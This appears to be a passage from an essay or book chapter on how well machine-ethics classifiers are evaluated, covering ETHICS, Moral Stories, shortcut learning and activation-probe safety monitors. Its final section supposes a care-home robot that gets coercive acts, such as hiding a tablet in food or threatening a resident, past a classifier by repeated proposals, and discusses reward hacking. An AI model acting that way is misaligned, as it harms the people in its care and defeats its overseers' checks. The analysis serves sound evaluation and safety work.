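ETHICS has an ordinary test set and a hard one. According to *Ethic-BERT* (Mahadi, Safwan and colleagues, 2025), the dataset's makers built the hard set by training two small language models, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, testing them on a pool of examples and keeping the items with the largest prediction errors. The table gives the original 2020 scores of three larger models trained on ETHICS, with the ordinary test first and the hard test second.

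| Model | Commonsense | Justice | Deontology | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 86.5% / 48.7% | 26.0% / 7.6% | 38.8% / 10.3% | 33.1% / 8.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% / 63.4% | 56.7% / 38.0% | 60.3% / 30.8% | 53.0% / 25.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% / 59.0% | 59.9% / 38.2% | 64.1% / 37.2% | 64.1% / 37.8% |

The commonsense column gives the share of single items judged correctly. The other three give the share of groups in which every item is correct, so a low score there can go with fairly high accuracy on single items. If errors within a group were independent, BERT-base's 26.0% on justice would correspond to about 71% of single items correct, since 0.71^4 is roughly 0.26.

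Mahadi and colleagues overlooked this difference. They trained their own version of BERT, scored it on single items, and reported its 78.2% on justice as a large improvement over the old 26.0%. On commonsense, where both scores count single items, their model scored the same as the old one on the ordinary test (86.5%) and only slightly better on the hard one (50.0% against 48.7%).

Part of BERT's fall from 86.5% to 48.7% comes from how the hard test's items were chosen, so the fall is weaker evidence that BERT had learned very little than it looks. The hard test consists largely of items that DistilBERT, a compressed copy of BERT, got wrong. A model that failed on exactly the same items as DistilBERT would score far below 50% on this test, however well it did on other items.

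Selecting failures also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose 5% of the labels in a pool are wrong, and a model matches 90% of the right labels but only 10% of the wrong ones. The model's own mistakes then cause failures on 9.5% of the pool, and wrong labels cause failures on another 4.5%, so about a third of the failures come from wrong labels. These percentages are invented, but the effect will appear whenever the model matches right labels more often than wrong ones.

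Newer models score about the same on the two tests. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models, which score a language model's possible answers to guide its training. Five leading ones scored 70 to 77% on the ordinary test and 70 to 74% on the hard one. The hard test was hard for the models of 2020, and a good score on it today mainly shows that a classifier lacks those models' weaknesses.

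Success on the hard test also doesn't guarantee success on other material. In *Towards Ethical Multimodal Systems*, Roger, Aïmeur and Rish (2023) tested the RoBERTa-large classifier from the table on 789 new question-and-answer pairs about pictures. It matched the most common human vote on 52% of them, while always answering "unethical" would have matched 49%. The test is rather unfair to the classifier, because only the voters saw the pictures.

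### Moral Stories and its three splits

*Moral Stories* (2020) takes the group approach further. Crowdworkers started from a social norm and wrote a situation, a person's intention, and two actions, one that follows the norm and one that breaks it, with the consequences of each. In one story the norm is that keeping children safe is responsible, and Kent wants to make his yard more secure. He installs cameras in the moral version and his children feel safer, while in the immoral version he installs an electric fence and one of them gets a shock.

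The dataset comes with three ways of dividing the stories into training and test sets:

- **Norm distance.** The makers cluster the norms by similarity and put stories from the most isolated clusters in the test set. The average isolation score is 0.05 in training and 0.16 in testing.
- **Lexical bias.** They list 100 words that occur mostly in moral actions or mostly in immoral ones. Stories with the fewest of these words go into the test set. The two actions in a training story contain 2.63 of them on average, and those in a test story none.
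- **Minimal pairs.** They measure how many edits would turn one action (or consequence) into the other, and test on the stories where the two are closest.

A classifier that passes the norm-distance test can judge behaviour under norms unlike those it trained on. But the clustering measures how similar the norms' wording is, and two norms can be worded very differently and still express the same moral idea. Passing the lexical test rules out reliance on those 100 words, but not on subtler cues.

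The minimal pairs differ more than their name suggests. For consequences, the average edit distance is 0.54 in the test set and 0.88 in training. These figures must be relative to length, since two different texts are always at least one edit apart. So even in the test set, paired consequences differ in about half of their text on average, while versions 1 and 2 of Mrs Hall's note differ in one word.

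The classifier's original scores depended heavily on how much of the story it received. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reports that it scored 84% from the action alone, 92% with the norm added, and up to 99.8% when it also had the situation, the intention and the consequences. When the input includes a consequence such as a child's electric shock, the verdict is nearly obvious.

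### Editing 333 stories by hand

To find out what explained the 99.8%, Fitzgerald edited the first 333 entries in Moral Stories in four ways and ran the edited versions through a RoBERTa classifier he had fine-tuned. He used ChatGPT to swap the names and genders and made the other edits himself.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Edited items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary test set) | | 2,000 | 99.6% |
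| Names or genders swapped | No | 324 | 100% |
| Irrelevant or misleading norm attached | No | 333 | 98.2% |
| Action openly praised or condemned | No | 227 | 77.1% |
| Praise or blame implied | No | 101 | 59.4% |
| Facts changed | Yes | 188 | 51.6% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures. It starts from 99.8%, which is the dataset makers' score, while Fitzgerald's own classifier started at 99.55%. It also gives 98.8% for misleading norms, but the results table has 98.3% for those and 98.2% for all the norm edits together.

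The 51.6% in the last row suggests that the classifier changed its verdict on about half the edited stories and kept the old one on the rest, which is far too many misses for it to be reliable. Each edit is supposed to reverse the label, and the classifier was almost always right about the unedited stories, so it would have scored close to 0% if it had ignored every edit. This row has attracted the most attention because its score looks like random guessing, but that reading may be wrong.

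The classifier handled changes to the setting best (71% of 35 edits) and changes to an object worst (26% of 23). In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes. Fitzgerald changed them to candy cigarettes, and the classifier missed the difference. Object edits were probably harder than average, but how much harder is uncertain because the sample is small (the Wilson interval is about 13% to 46%).

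Fitzgerald doesn't report having anyone else check the new labels, and some of them are doubtful. In one example, George calls an ambulance for a small nail cut that hardly bleeds, which the dataset counts as wrong. Fitzgerald made the nail rusty and relabelled the call as moral, but a rusty nail is a reason for a tetanus jab, not an ambulance. In another example, Brad encourages his wife to join his workouts, and the edit changes her from gaining weight to losing it. As printed, the action is labelled "moral" both before and after the edit.

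However, bad labels cannot explain most of the fall. Even if a fifth of the 188 labels were wrong and the classifier had been right in all of those cases, its accuracy would rise only to about 72%.

The edits are also longer than the abstract's "3-5 words" suggests, since Fitzgerald gives that figure only for the smallest. To make a mother's beach holiday immoral, he added about 16 words saying that she leaves her newborn in its crib and comes home to find it dead. Some failures therefore involved changes that would be obvious to any human reader.

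Replacing the stated norm with a misleading one left the classifier's verdict the same 98% of the time. Fitzgerald suggests that a trained model, like a person with settled habits, no longer needs reminding that stealing is wrong. This stability is reassuring when the norm is misleading, but adding a new care home policy to the input helps only if the policy can change the verdict. A new rule about heart medicine might well have no effect on such a classifier. The test doesn't settle whether it would, because the consequences in the input may have made the norm unnecessary.

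### Rewordings that change more than the words

The clearest of Fitzgerald's rewordings add open praise or blame. One edited sentence says that Alan displayed "moral behavior" by coercing his classmates into giving money to charity. The verdict should stay the same because he still coerces them. The classifier got 77% of such cases right.

The 59% for implied praise or blame is harder to interpret because, as Fitzgerald acknowledges, these edits resemble changes of fact. One edit adds "threateningly" to a case in which Murray holds out a hand for a cat to sniff. That arguably describes a different action, so a different verdict could be justified. A rewording test depends on judging correctly, in advance, that the edits change nothing relevant.

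Saim and Jiang ran a larger test of this kind on 1,008 items from the hard justice set. GPT-5.1 added an emotion to each claim, using the same two emotions, one positive and one negative, for all four claims in a contrast group. Seven language models then rated every version from 1 to 7. Saim and Jiang counted a flip when the added emotion made the unreasonable claims score higher on average than the reasonable ones.

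Flips occurred in 3 to 20% of groups. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 20% with negative emotions, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at 3 to 4%. Saim and Jiang also report that the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims shrank in 18 to 58% of groups. These figures are less serious than they sound, because purely random changes in the ratings would shrink the gap about half the time.

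Four people rated 100 situations from a different dataset, and their ratings did not shift consistently in the direction of the emotion. The comparison is small, and whether an emotion is irrelevant is a moral question. Remorse made the models more lenient, and it has the same effect on many people.

### Where the scores stand

The basic form of Moral Stories is now too easy for good language models. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 which action was better in each of 100 sampled stories. All six got every story right, which rules out error rates above about 3% for similar stories. In a separate run with 400 stories, GPT-5 scored 98.8%.

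Two open models did much worse in the larger run. Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.8% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.9%, the same as guessing. Qwen probably had trouble with the prompt or the answer format. Weak moral judgement is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4o-mini got 100 out of 100 in the first run. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that reward models, some with only about 7 billion parameters, picked the better course of action in 88 to 95% of stories from the norm-distance test without seeing the norm.

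Scores on ETHICS are lower and harder to interpret. The six OpenAI models got 67 to 84% on 100 commonsense items. In most of the errors, the model gave a clear verdict that disagreed with the label, but in others it hedged or used forum slang that the scoring program could not recognise.

The larger run took 100 items from each of the other four categories, and the three models averaged 58 to 67%. These averages mean little because all the utilitarianism items in the sample had the same right answer, so a program that always gave it would have scored 100%. In the virtue sample, the right answer was "trait does not apply" 88% of the time, and GPT-5 scored 40%. The justice and deontology scores, which were between 73% and 84%, are more informative.

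The wording of the prompt can affect scores more than the choice of model. On commonsense contrast pairs, the five reward models tested by Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored between 39% and 89% when the prompt was a fixed general question, and between 96% and 99.6% when it stated the task. INF-ORM-70B rose from 39% to 99.6% on the same pairs, so it could evidently already tell the better action from the worse one.

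Even 99.6% accuracy on pairs is weaker evidence for a classifier than it appears, because a reward model only has to rank the better action above the worse one. The care-home robot meets one refusal at a time and must decide whether to accept or report it. A program could rank every confused resident's refusal as more worrying than the matching refusal from a lucid resident, and still accept them all because its threshold for reporting is too high.

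Scoring by whole groups is closer to what the robot has to do, and it leaves more room for improvement. On JETHICS, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 94% of single commonsense items right. It got every member right in 73% of the groups about what people deserve, but in only 53% of the groups about impartial treatment. If errors were independent, getting 53% of groups of four entirely right would correspond to getting about 85% of single items right.

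Some of the remaining errors are probably in the labels. Takeshita and Rzepka's annotators agreed well in most categories, but their kappa for utilitarianism was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. GPT-4o was marked wrong, for example, for disagreeing that it is "unacceptable" for a parent to cook garlic stir-fry for a daughter's lunch before her date, though many parents might disagree too. But GPT-4o plainly misread another case, condemning someone for going shopping in midsummer without leaving a child in the car. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's relabelling raises the same doubt about the labels in the English original, so nobody should expect, or even want, a classifier to reach 100% on ETHICS.

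The scores could instead be too high because the models were trained on the answers. Both datasets have been public since 2020, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have included them. They did not test for memorised items, so the size of any effect is unknown. Contamination is a particular problem for the norm-distance split. The split was a sound test for a classifier trained only on the other stories, but nobody can hold a family of norms out of training data that covers much of the internet.

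New contrast pairs avoid this problem, at least until someone publishes them. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs made up of a better and a worse version of a short phrase, differing by one to three tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers wrote the pairs before running any pretrained model on them. They also used no model's output when picking 225 pairs for people to rate, so no model's failures shaped the selection.

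Of the 225 pairs, 89 differ morally, for example in harm or honesty. Another 96 differ by a non-moral standard such as etiquette or good reasoning, and the other 40 differ only descriptively. The non-moral pairs are a useful control. If a model separates good manners from bad as sharply as honesty from deceit, its success on the moral pairs may come from a general distinction between better and worse.

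The care home's designers could do something similar on a small scale. They could write 30 refusals, change one relevant fact in each, have two nurses separately label all 60 notes, and set the labeled notes aside before training begins. If the classifier then judged both notes correctly in all 30 pairs, they could rule out failure rates above about 10% on such pairs, but only for the kinds of change they had thought to write.

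## Classifiers that learn wording instead of the moral difference

Program B judged Mrs Hall's contrast pair correctly because it reported a refusal whenever the nurse's note contained "confused". The word is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in the training set but does not make the behaviour right or wrong.

### Shortcuts that arise by chance

Suppose a training set records 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features of each case, such as whether the note mentions breakfast, and each occurs at random half the time. A feature separates n labelled cases perfectly if it is present in every "report" case and absent from every "accept" case, or the reverse. Each of these two patterns has a probability of (1/2)^n, so the expected number of perfect separators is

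1,000 × 2 × (1/2)^n

The number of perfect separators expected by chance is about two for 10 cases and about 0.002 for 20 cases, so a perfect separator of 20 cases is very unlikely to be an accident.

That is only true of single features, and most learners combine them. The 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and a learner could test whether exactly one feature in a pair is present. On average, about one of these tests will separate 20 cases by chance. A weighted sum of all 1,000 features can almost always reproduce any verdicts on 20 cases, even verdicts assigned by coin toss. A perfect fit to a small training set is therefore very weak evidence, just as it was for the rival rules that fitted MedEthEx's four cases.

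A held-out test exposes this kind of shortcut. A feature that matched the training labels by accident will match about half of the new labels, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels in a test set.

### Shortcuts that hold throughout the domain

Now suppose that all the home's confused residents live on the top floor, and that every note begins with a room number. The floor predicts the right verdict in all 100 training cases and all 20 test cases, and it would still do so in 10,000 cases because of how the home assigns rooms. A classifier that relies on room numbers would therefore get a perfect score, but it would misjudge a lucid resident who moved to the top floor or a confused one who moved down.

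A few exceptions may not help much. If the floor gives the wrong verdict in 1% of refusals, a training set of 100 refusals has a 37% chance of containing no exceptions. A set of 10,000 would contain about 100, but a classifier that ignored them would still be 99% accurate, so learning them could raise its accuracy by only one percentage point.

Such shortcuts are more likely in narrow domains because the cases vary so little. The same few nurses fill in the same form about the same medicines, so many irrelevant details correlate with the relevant ones. More varied cases would break the correlation, but the designers chose a narrow domain partly to avoid collecting them.

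### Probes

A small training set may be enough if a large language model already represents the difference between right and wrong, because a classifier then only has to find that representation. As the model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers while the language model stays unchanged. Running a probe takes little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway.

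In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that sort requests to a chatbot into harmful and harmless. They took at most 500 items from each of seven collections of harmful requests and four of harmless ones. Their main probe was a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes. Its only input was the last layer's activations for the last token.

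In the usual kind of test, which mixed one harmful collection with one harmless collection and held back 20% of the items, accuracy was above 98% for every combination. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) were then tested on three collections that were not in their training data.

| Language model | Own sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
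|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.2% | 81.4% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so 29.5% is a recall score and doesn't mean that the probe did worse than guessing. A probe that called everything harmless would score 0% on HarmBench and 100% on Dolly. The average of the two scores is a fairer summary. For the 4B Gemma model, that average is about 57%, compared with 50% for a probe that ignores its input. A badly placed threshold could explain part of the drop, but very little of the performance behind the 99.6% score transferred to these datasets.

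The most likely reason the classifiers learned wording instead of the moral difference is how their training sets were built. Every harmful request came from one collection and every harmless request from another, so anything that distinguishes the two collections, such as length or tone, also predicts the label. Adding more requests from the same two collections would not solve this problem.

### What the probes had learned

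Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out which cues the probes were using. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and short word sequences occur in each class. These scored between 84% and 100% on the usual test, mostly above 95%, so a high score on that test doesn't show that a probe has learned what harm is. The probes may still rely on different cues from the naive Bayes classifiers, even where their scores are similar.

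The second, more direct control used GPT-4o to replace the harmful terms in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of the altered requests as harmless. Similarly, when Fitzgerald edited Moral Stories to change the facts, the verdict often stayed the same.

GPT-4o then rephrased some of these harmless requests without changing their meaning, and the probes judged 83 to 100% of the new versions correctly. Much of the earlier error therefore came from phrasing typical of the harmful collections. Some of it may have come from the odd English of the altered requests, which rephrasing would also have fixed.

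Single words also caused the probes to misclassify prompts. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in innocent questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

Changing the probe made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models all recognised less than half of AdvBench. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on the altered requests.

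The language models themselves did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a request was safe, classifying 96.5 to 100% of requests correctly on two harmful and two harmless collections. This suggests that the models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and that the probes failed to detect this distinction. But the test covered only the original collections, so the results don't show how the models would have handled the altered requests or XSTest.

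### Context that the words leave out

In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem goes deeper than badly built training sets. Language models learn what words mean from the words that appear around them, so texts with similar wording tend to get similar representations. Moral judgement, they argue, depends on pragmatics, the part of meaning that comes from unstated context such as norms and intentions. For example, kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling one's mother about smoking weed share almost no wording, but annotators put both under the same moral concern, authority and its subversion. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch the "pragmatic dilemma" and predict that a model will judge a new situation well only if it has learned from very similar ones.

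They studied three tasks, using Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of chatbot replies with moral annotations. For a situation such as reminding a colleague who crashed into your car to pay for the repairs, a model has to do one of the following:

- name the moral foundation, or type of moral concern, at stake (fairness);
- write a rule of thumb (if you crash into someone's car, you should pay for the repairs);
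- give the judgement ("you should").

For the first task, they compared moral classification with sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a sentence is positive or negative. They trained BERT on sets of 1,000 to 210,000 examples. As the sets grew, accuracy on unseen sentences rose towards 100% for sentiment. For moral classification, it didn't improve at all on Social Chemistry and barely improved on the Moral Integrity Corpus.

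The result is striking, but I don't think it establishes the pragmatic dilemma. To make the comparison fair, Liu and colleagues reduced the moral labels to two. For Social Chemistry, these were "loyalty" and everything else, which combined fairness, harm, purity and authority. The classifiers also had to identify the type of concern, and a classifier could be bad at that but still good at telling what is acceptable from what is not.

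Noisy labels could also explain the plateau. Liu and colleagues deny that the task is too hard, because BERT reached nearly 100% on some of the moral training sets. But a network can memorise inconsistent labels, and no amount of data would let it predict such labels on new samples. Inconsistent labels are plausible here, since all annotators agreed on only 26% of the samples in the Moral Integrity Corpus.

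Liu and colleagues also checked whether trained models judge new situations by their resemblance to training situations. For each test situation, they sampled training situations and scored each by how similar its activations were to the test situation's and how well the model had learned its verdict. In at least 97% of the tests on judgements, the model leaned more towards the verdicts of the higher-scoring half. This supports their account of how the models generalise, but the analysis gives less support to the contrast with sentiment, because even for sentiment only about half of the ten highest-scoring training examples had the same label as the test sentence.

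### Spelling out the missing steps

If the trouble is unstated context, one remedy is to state it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained small models to work through four steps before giving a verdict on a chatbot's reply:

1. Identify the actions that the reply mentions.
2. Work out their likely consequences.
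3. Decide which moral foundations the actions uphold or violate.
4. Judge whether the reply is positive or negative about them.

A larger model, DeepSeek, wrote the worked examples for training, with the correct answers in front of it.

They tested this on three tasks: naming the foundations behind a rule of thumb, judging a reply when told the foundations, and judging a reply while also inferring the foundations. The third is closest to what an ethical classifier has to do. The possible verdicts were "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". They used only the 26% of samples with full agreement.

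Models trained with the four steps gave the right verdict 69 to 77% of the time, depending on the model, the task and the amount of training data. Models trained on ordinary step-by-step explanations, also written by DeepSeek, are the best comparison, and they scored 63 to 67%. Averaged over three models and three sizes of training set, accuracy was about 72% with the four steps and 64% with ordinary explanations. Models trained to give the verdict directly scored only 15 to 50%. Several of these scores are below the 33% expected from guessing, so some of the models were probably failing at something more basic than moral judgement.

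The gain of 8 points is useful, but it only shows local generalisation, because the training and test replies came from the same corpus. The models also seem to have partly learned the corpus's conventions. When Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek directly, it matched the annotators on only 47% of judgements, while a one-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek's explanations matched them on about 71%. The smaller model probably did better because it had learned when these annotators say "neutral", rather than because it understands morality better than DeepSeek.

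Neither more training data nor a larger model steadily improved results. When inferring the foundations behind a rule of thumb, the smallest model did best with the smallest training set, scoring 85%, and fell to 77% with the full set.

### Do larger models or better data remove the problem?

Evidence on whether larger models help is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the largest Gemma and Llama models did worse on unseen harmful collections than the smaller ones. But in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found that spam-detection probes often needed fewer examples of spam on larger models, though they note that spam is a relatively simple concept for a modern model.

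There is stronger evidence for improving the training data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. The first training examples GPT-4o wrote relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had the model vary the situations, tone, length and language. They also removed examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor". The probes then did well on real conversations and medical records unlike the training data, with an average AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

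Some shortcuts survived this treatment. The best probe flagged someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance. This is a reason for the care home to label some of its own refusals, even if a probe trained elsewhere seems good.

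Google DeepMind has used probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that broad generalisation took both varied training data and a better probe design. The training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks. On a test that weights false alarms about ordinary requests most heavily, the error fell from 6.2% for a simple averaging probe to 2.6% for the design they selected. Even with lookalikes in the training data, the selected probe flagged 6.7% of the harmless lookalikes, compared with 0.7% of ordinary requests, so small moral differences remained much harder to judge than large ones.

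### How many kinds of case a small set must cover

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for small training sets. One set of probes judged whether a chatbot's reply could harm a person. Three of the four test collections paired each prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that recognised only the topic would have scored an AUROC of 0.5 on them. After training on 80 machine-written conversations, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. Training on 590 conversations raised this only to 0.97.

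The probes relied on more than 80 labelled examples. Checkervarty decided when to stop training by testing them on another 290 labelled conversations, which came from the same sources as the test collections. The result still shows that a probe can learn much more than topic from a few hundred examples.

Checkervarty also measured how well training on one kind of conversation prepares a probe for the others. If a domain has K kinds of case, and a probe trained on one kind has an AUROC of T on the rest, a mixed training set needs to be roughly R times as large as a set made up only of the kind being tested, where

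R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If T is 1, what the probe learns from one kind of case carries over to all the others, and R is 1. If T is 0.5, nothing carries over, and R equals K. For harmful replies in real conversations, K was 4 and T was 0.75, so the formula gives 2.5, matching Checkervarty's measurement. For probes that judged whether a reply had followed the user's instructions, K was 6 and T was 0.59, so the formula gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The formula is a rule of thumb, and on the real conversations it was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 test collections.

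The care home's designers could measure T themselves by training a classifier only on refused painkillers and testing it on refused heart medicines. A low score would suggest that the classifier had learned something specific to painkillers and that the designers needed examples of each kind of medicine.

They would still have very few refusals by confused residents, perhaps five in a hundred. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this imbalance with 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or dishonesty. Using all the negative examples, instead of an equal number of each, raised the AUROC of their best probes by about 0.05. Adding a moderate number of machine-written variations on the positive examples also helped, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. But adding ten or twenty times as many variations as real examples made the probes worse, probably because they learned the writing model's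 style as a new shortcut.

### What matched pairs can repair

Training on contrast pairs counters shortcuts more directly, because the topic no longer predicts the label. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used pairs of requests on the same subject, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work such as analysis or defence. Five probes trained on 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca had an AUROC above 0.99 on a broad test. On 70 matched pairs, their AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86.

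The thresholds failed more badly than the rankings. With thresholds set in advance to catch about 95% of harmful requests, the probes caught 94 to 100% of those in the pairs but also blocked 69 to 99% of the harmless partners. They had mostly learned to recognise dangerous subjects. But they blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 40 to 80% for Wang and colleagues' probes. Doing well on harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary therefore doesn't guarantee doing well on matched pairs.

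When Schwarz trained classifiers for three of the models on the pairs themselves, the AUROC on unseen pairs rose to between 0.98 and 0.995. The same classifiers scored 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. The activations already contained the distinction, but the classifiers trained on broad data had not learned it. This is the best evidence that better training data can solve the problem.

However, classifiers that only counted words or strings of letters scored about 0.95 when Schwarz trained them on the same pairs, and adding the probes' scores to theirs gave no measurable improvement. Language models had drafted the pairs, and the harmful and harmless versions evidently still differed in wording. Some of those differences may be legitimate, since a request to analyse a program and a request to deploy it need different verbs, but others may only reflect how the model that wrote them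 tends to phrase things. The care home's designers could check their own 30 pairs by training a word-counting classifier on the home's old notes. If it judges the pairs as well as their own classifier does, they should rewrite the pairs in more varied language before trusting the score.

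## When an agent acts on the classifier's verdicts

All the tests so far used cases that somebody else had collected. An agent that consults a classifier before acting produces its own cases, and if it seeks rewarding actions, those cases are a skewed selection. A classifier can therefore score well on a fixed test set while the agent that relies on it often violates the norms of its setting.

### How a search finds the classifier's mistakes

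Suppose the care-home robot earns a reward for each tablet that a resident takes on time, and a classifier must pass every action before the robot carries it out. When Mrs Hall refuses her painkiller, the robot could still earn the reward by crushing the tablet into her yoghurt, or by telling her that her daughter will stop visiting. The classifier blocks 98% of such bad actions and wrongly passes 2%. If the robot has 50 attractive bad actions to try, and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

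1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

The robot can get a bad action past the classifier without intending to, just by proposing another action each time the classifier blocks one. Once a bad action has passed, it will probably pass again, so the robot can repeat it with every dose. The robot could then override nearly all of Mrs Hall's refusals, even though the classifier passes only 2% of the possible bad actions.

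Errors are rarely independent, though, because a classifier tends to judge similar actions alike. If the 50 actions are all versions of one trick and get the same verdict, the chance that any of them passes falls to 2%. With ten tricks in five versions each, it is about 18%. The expected number of wrongly passed actions is still one in each of these cases, so correlated failures happen less often but let more actions through at once. If a hundred homes use the same classifier, it will tend to make the same mistakes in all of them.

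*Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) gives a real example of clustered errors. The programs in this contest looked for vandalism in Wikidata, a public database of facts that anyone can edit. They performed steadily for seven weeks, then much worse when one user made a series of 1,287 erroneous edits, more than a tenth of all the edits labelled as vandalism in the two-month test.

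The classifier's errors may also be correlated with reward, which helps the agent. The most rewarding bad actions may be unlike anything in the training set, and the classifier may be worse at judging them. If it wrongly approves 10% of those actions instead of 2%, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts is approved is over 99%.

### Choosing the action with the highest score

Many agents rank actions by a classifier's score instead of using a yes-or-no verdict. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. A program produces one of three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed score ranks the third output highest, although it is the least acceptable. The score looks sound on ordinary outputs because it correctly ranks the first above the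 second, and the third rarely appears.

The program now draws several outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest score. This procedure is simpler than the paper's, which makes high-scoring outputs exponentially more likely, but it has the same effect. The average acceptability is 0.74 with one draw and rises to 0.84 with five, since the program can usually choose the best output over the second best. It falls to 0.58 with 50 draws, because there is then a 64% chance that the rare output is among them, and to 0.41 with 200 draws.

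Some selection can therefore help before further selection does harm, but the early improvement is not guaranteed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the same process for five outputs and two flawed scores. With one score, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as the number of draws grows. With the other, whose error favours a different output, the average falls from the start.

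Experiments with trained models show a similar pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports Gao and colleagues' finding that the gap between a learned score and true quality grows predictably as a model optimises the score harder. Retraining the scorer on new human feedback slows this down, but each round helps less. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained against a learned scorer of reasoning steps reached near-perfect scores while their real accuracy stagnated. This work is not about ethics, but an ethical classifier used as a reward also produces a learned score, and there is no obvious reason it would be harder to exploit.

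### False alarms when violations are rare

A stricter classifier would leave fewer mistakes for the agent to find, but it would also block more harmless actions. The precision of its alarms depends on how common violations are. If π is the share of acts that break a norm, R the detector's recall, and F the share of harmless acts that it wrongly flags, the precision is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 2% of acts break a norm, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 acts, 20 are violations, and the detector catches 18. It also flags 49 of the other 980 acts. Only 18 of the 67 flagged acts, or about 27%, are violations.

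Real violations can be much rarer than that. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) found 17 cases of vandalism in a random sample of 10,000 edits by people. At that rate, only 3% of the same detector's alarms would be right. The Wikidata classifier was evidently better than this imaginary one, because it scored all 17 cases at 93% or higher. But the paper estimates that collecting a representative set of vandalism would take 100,000 to a million labelled edits, which is far more labelling than a care home could do.

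The robot's search may also lead it to propose violations far more often than a person would commit them. If half of its proposals were violations, about 95% of the detector's alarms would be right. The alarms would look much more trustworthy, but missed violations would rise from 0.2% to 5% of all proposals. High precision in use can therefore be a sign that the agent is proposing many bad actions.

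### Game-playing agents with a classifier trained on a comic

In 2021 experiments with text games, Al Nahian and colleagues tested whether a classifier could improve an agent's conduct. Their agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to favour the actions that earn more. They used the classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant* and did not train it further on the games.

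At each step, an agent chose from a list of commands, such as "go west" or "aid". Crowdworkers had written three fuller descriptions of each command, and the classifier read one of them, picked at random. It produced one number for how normative the act seemed, N, and one for how non-normative it seemed, M. The researchers compared three ways of using these numbers:

- **Approval:** multiply the task reward by N.
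- **Net approval:** multiply the task reward by N − M, so that reward for a condemned act becomes a penalty.
- **Policy shaping:** leave the reward alone, but multiply the agent's preference score for each command by N − M before it chooses.

A fourth agent learned from the task reward only.

In the playground game, a child gets ready for a match and can also help or annoy teammates. All four agents earned the maximum task reward. The task-only agent learned to skip the optional acts, while the agents using approval and policy shaping devoted about 40% of their counted actions to them.

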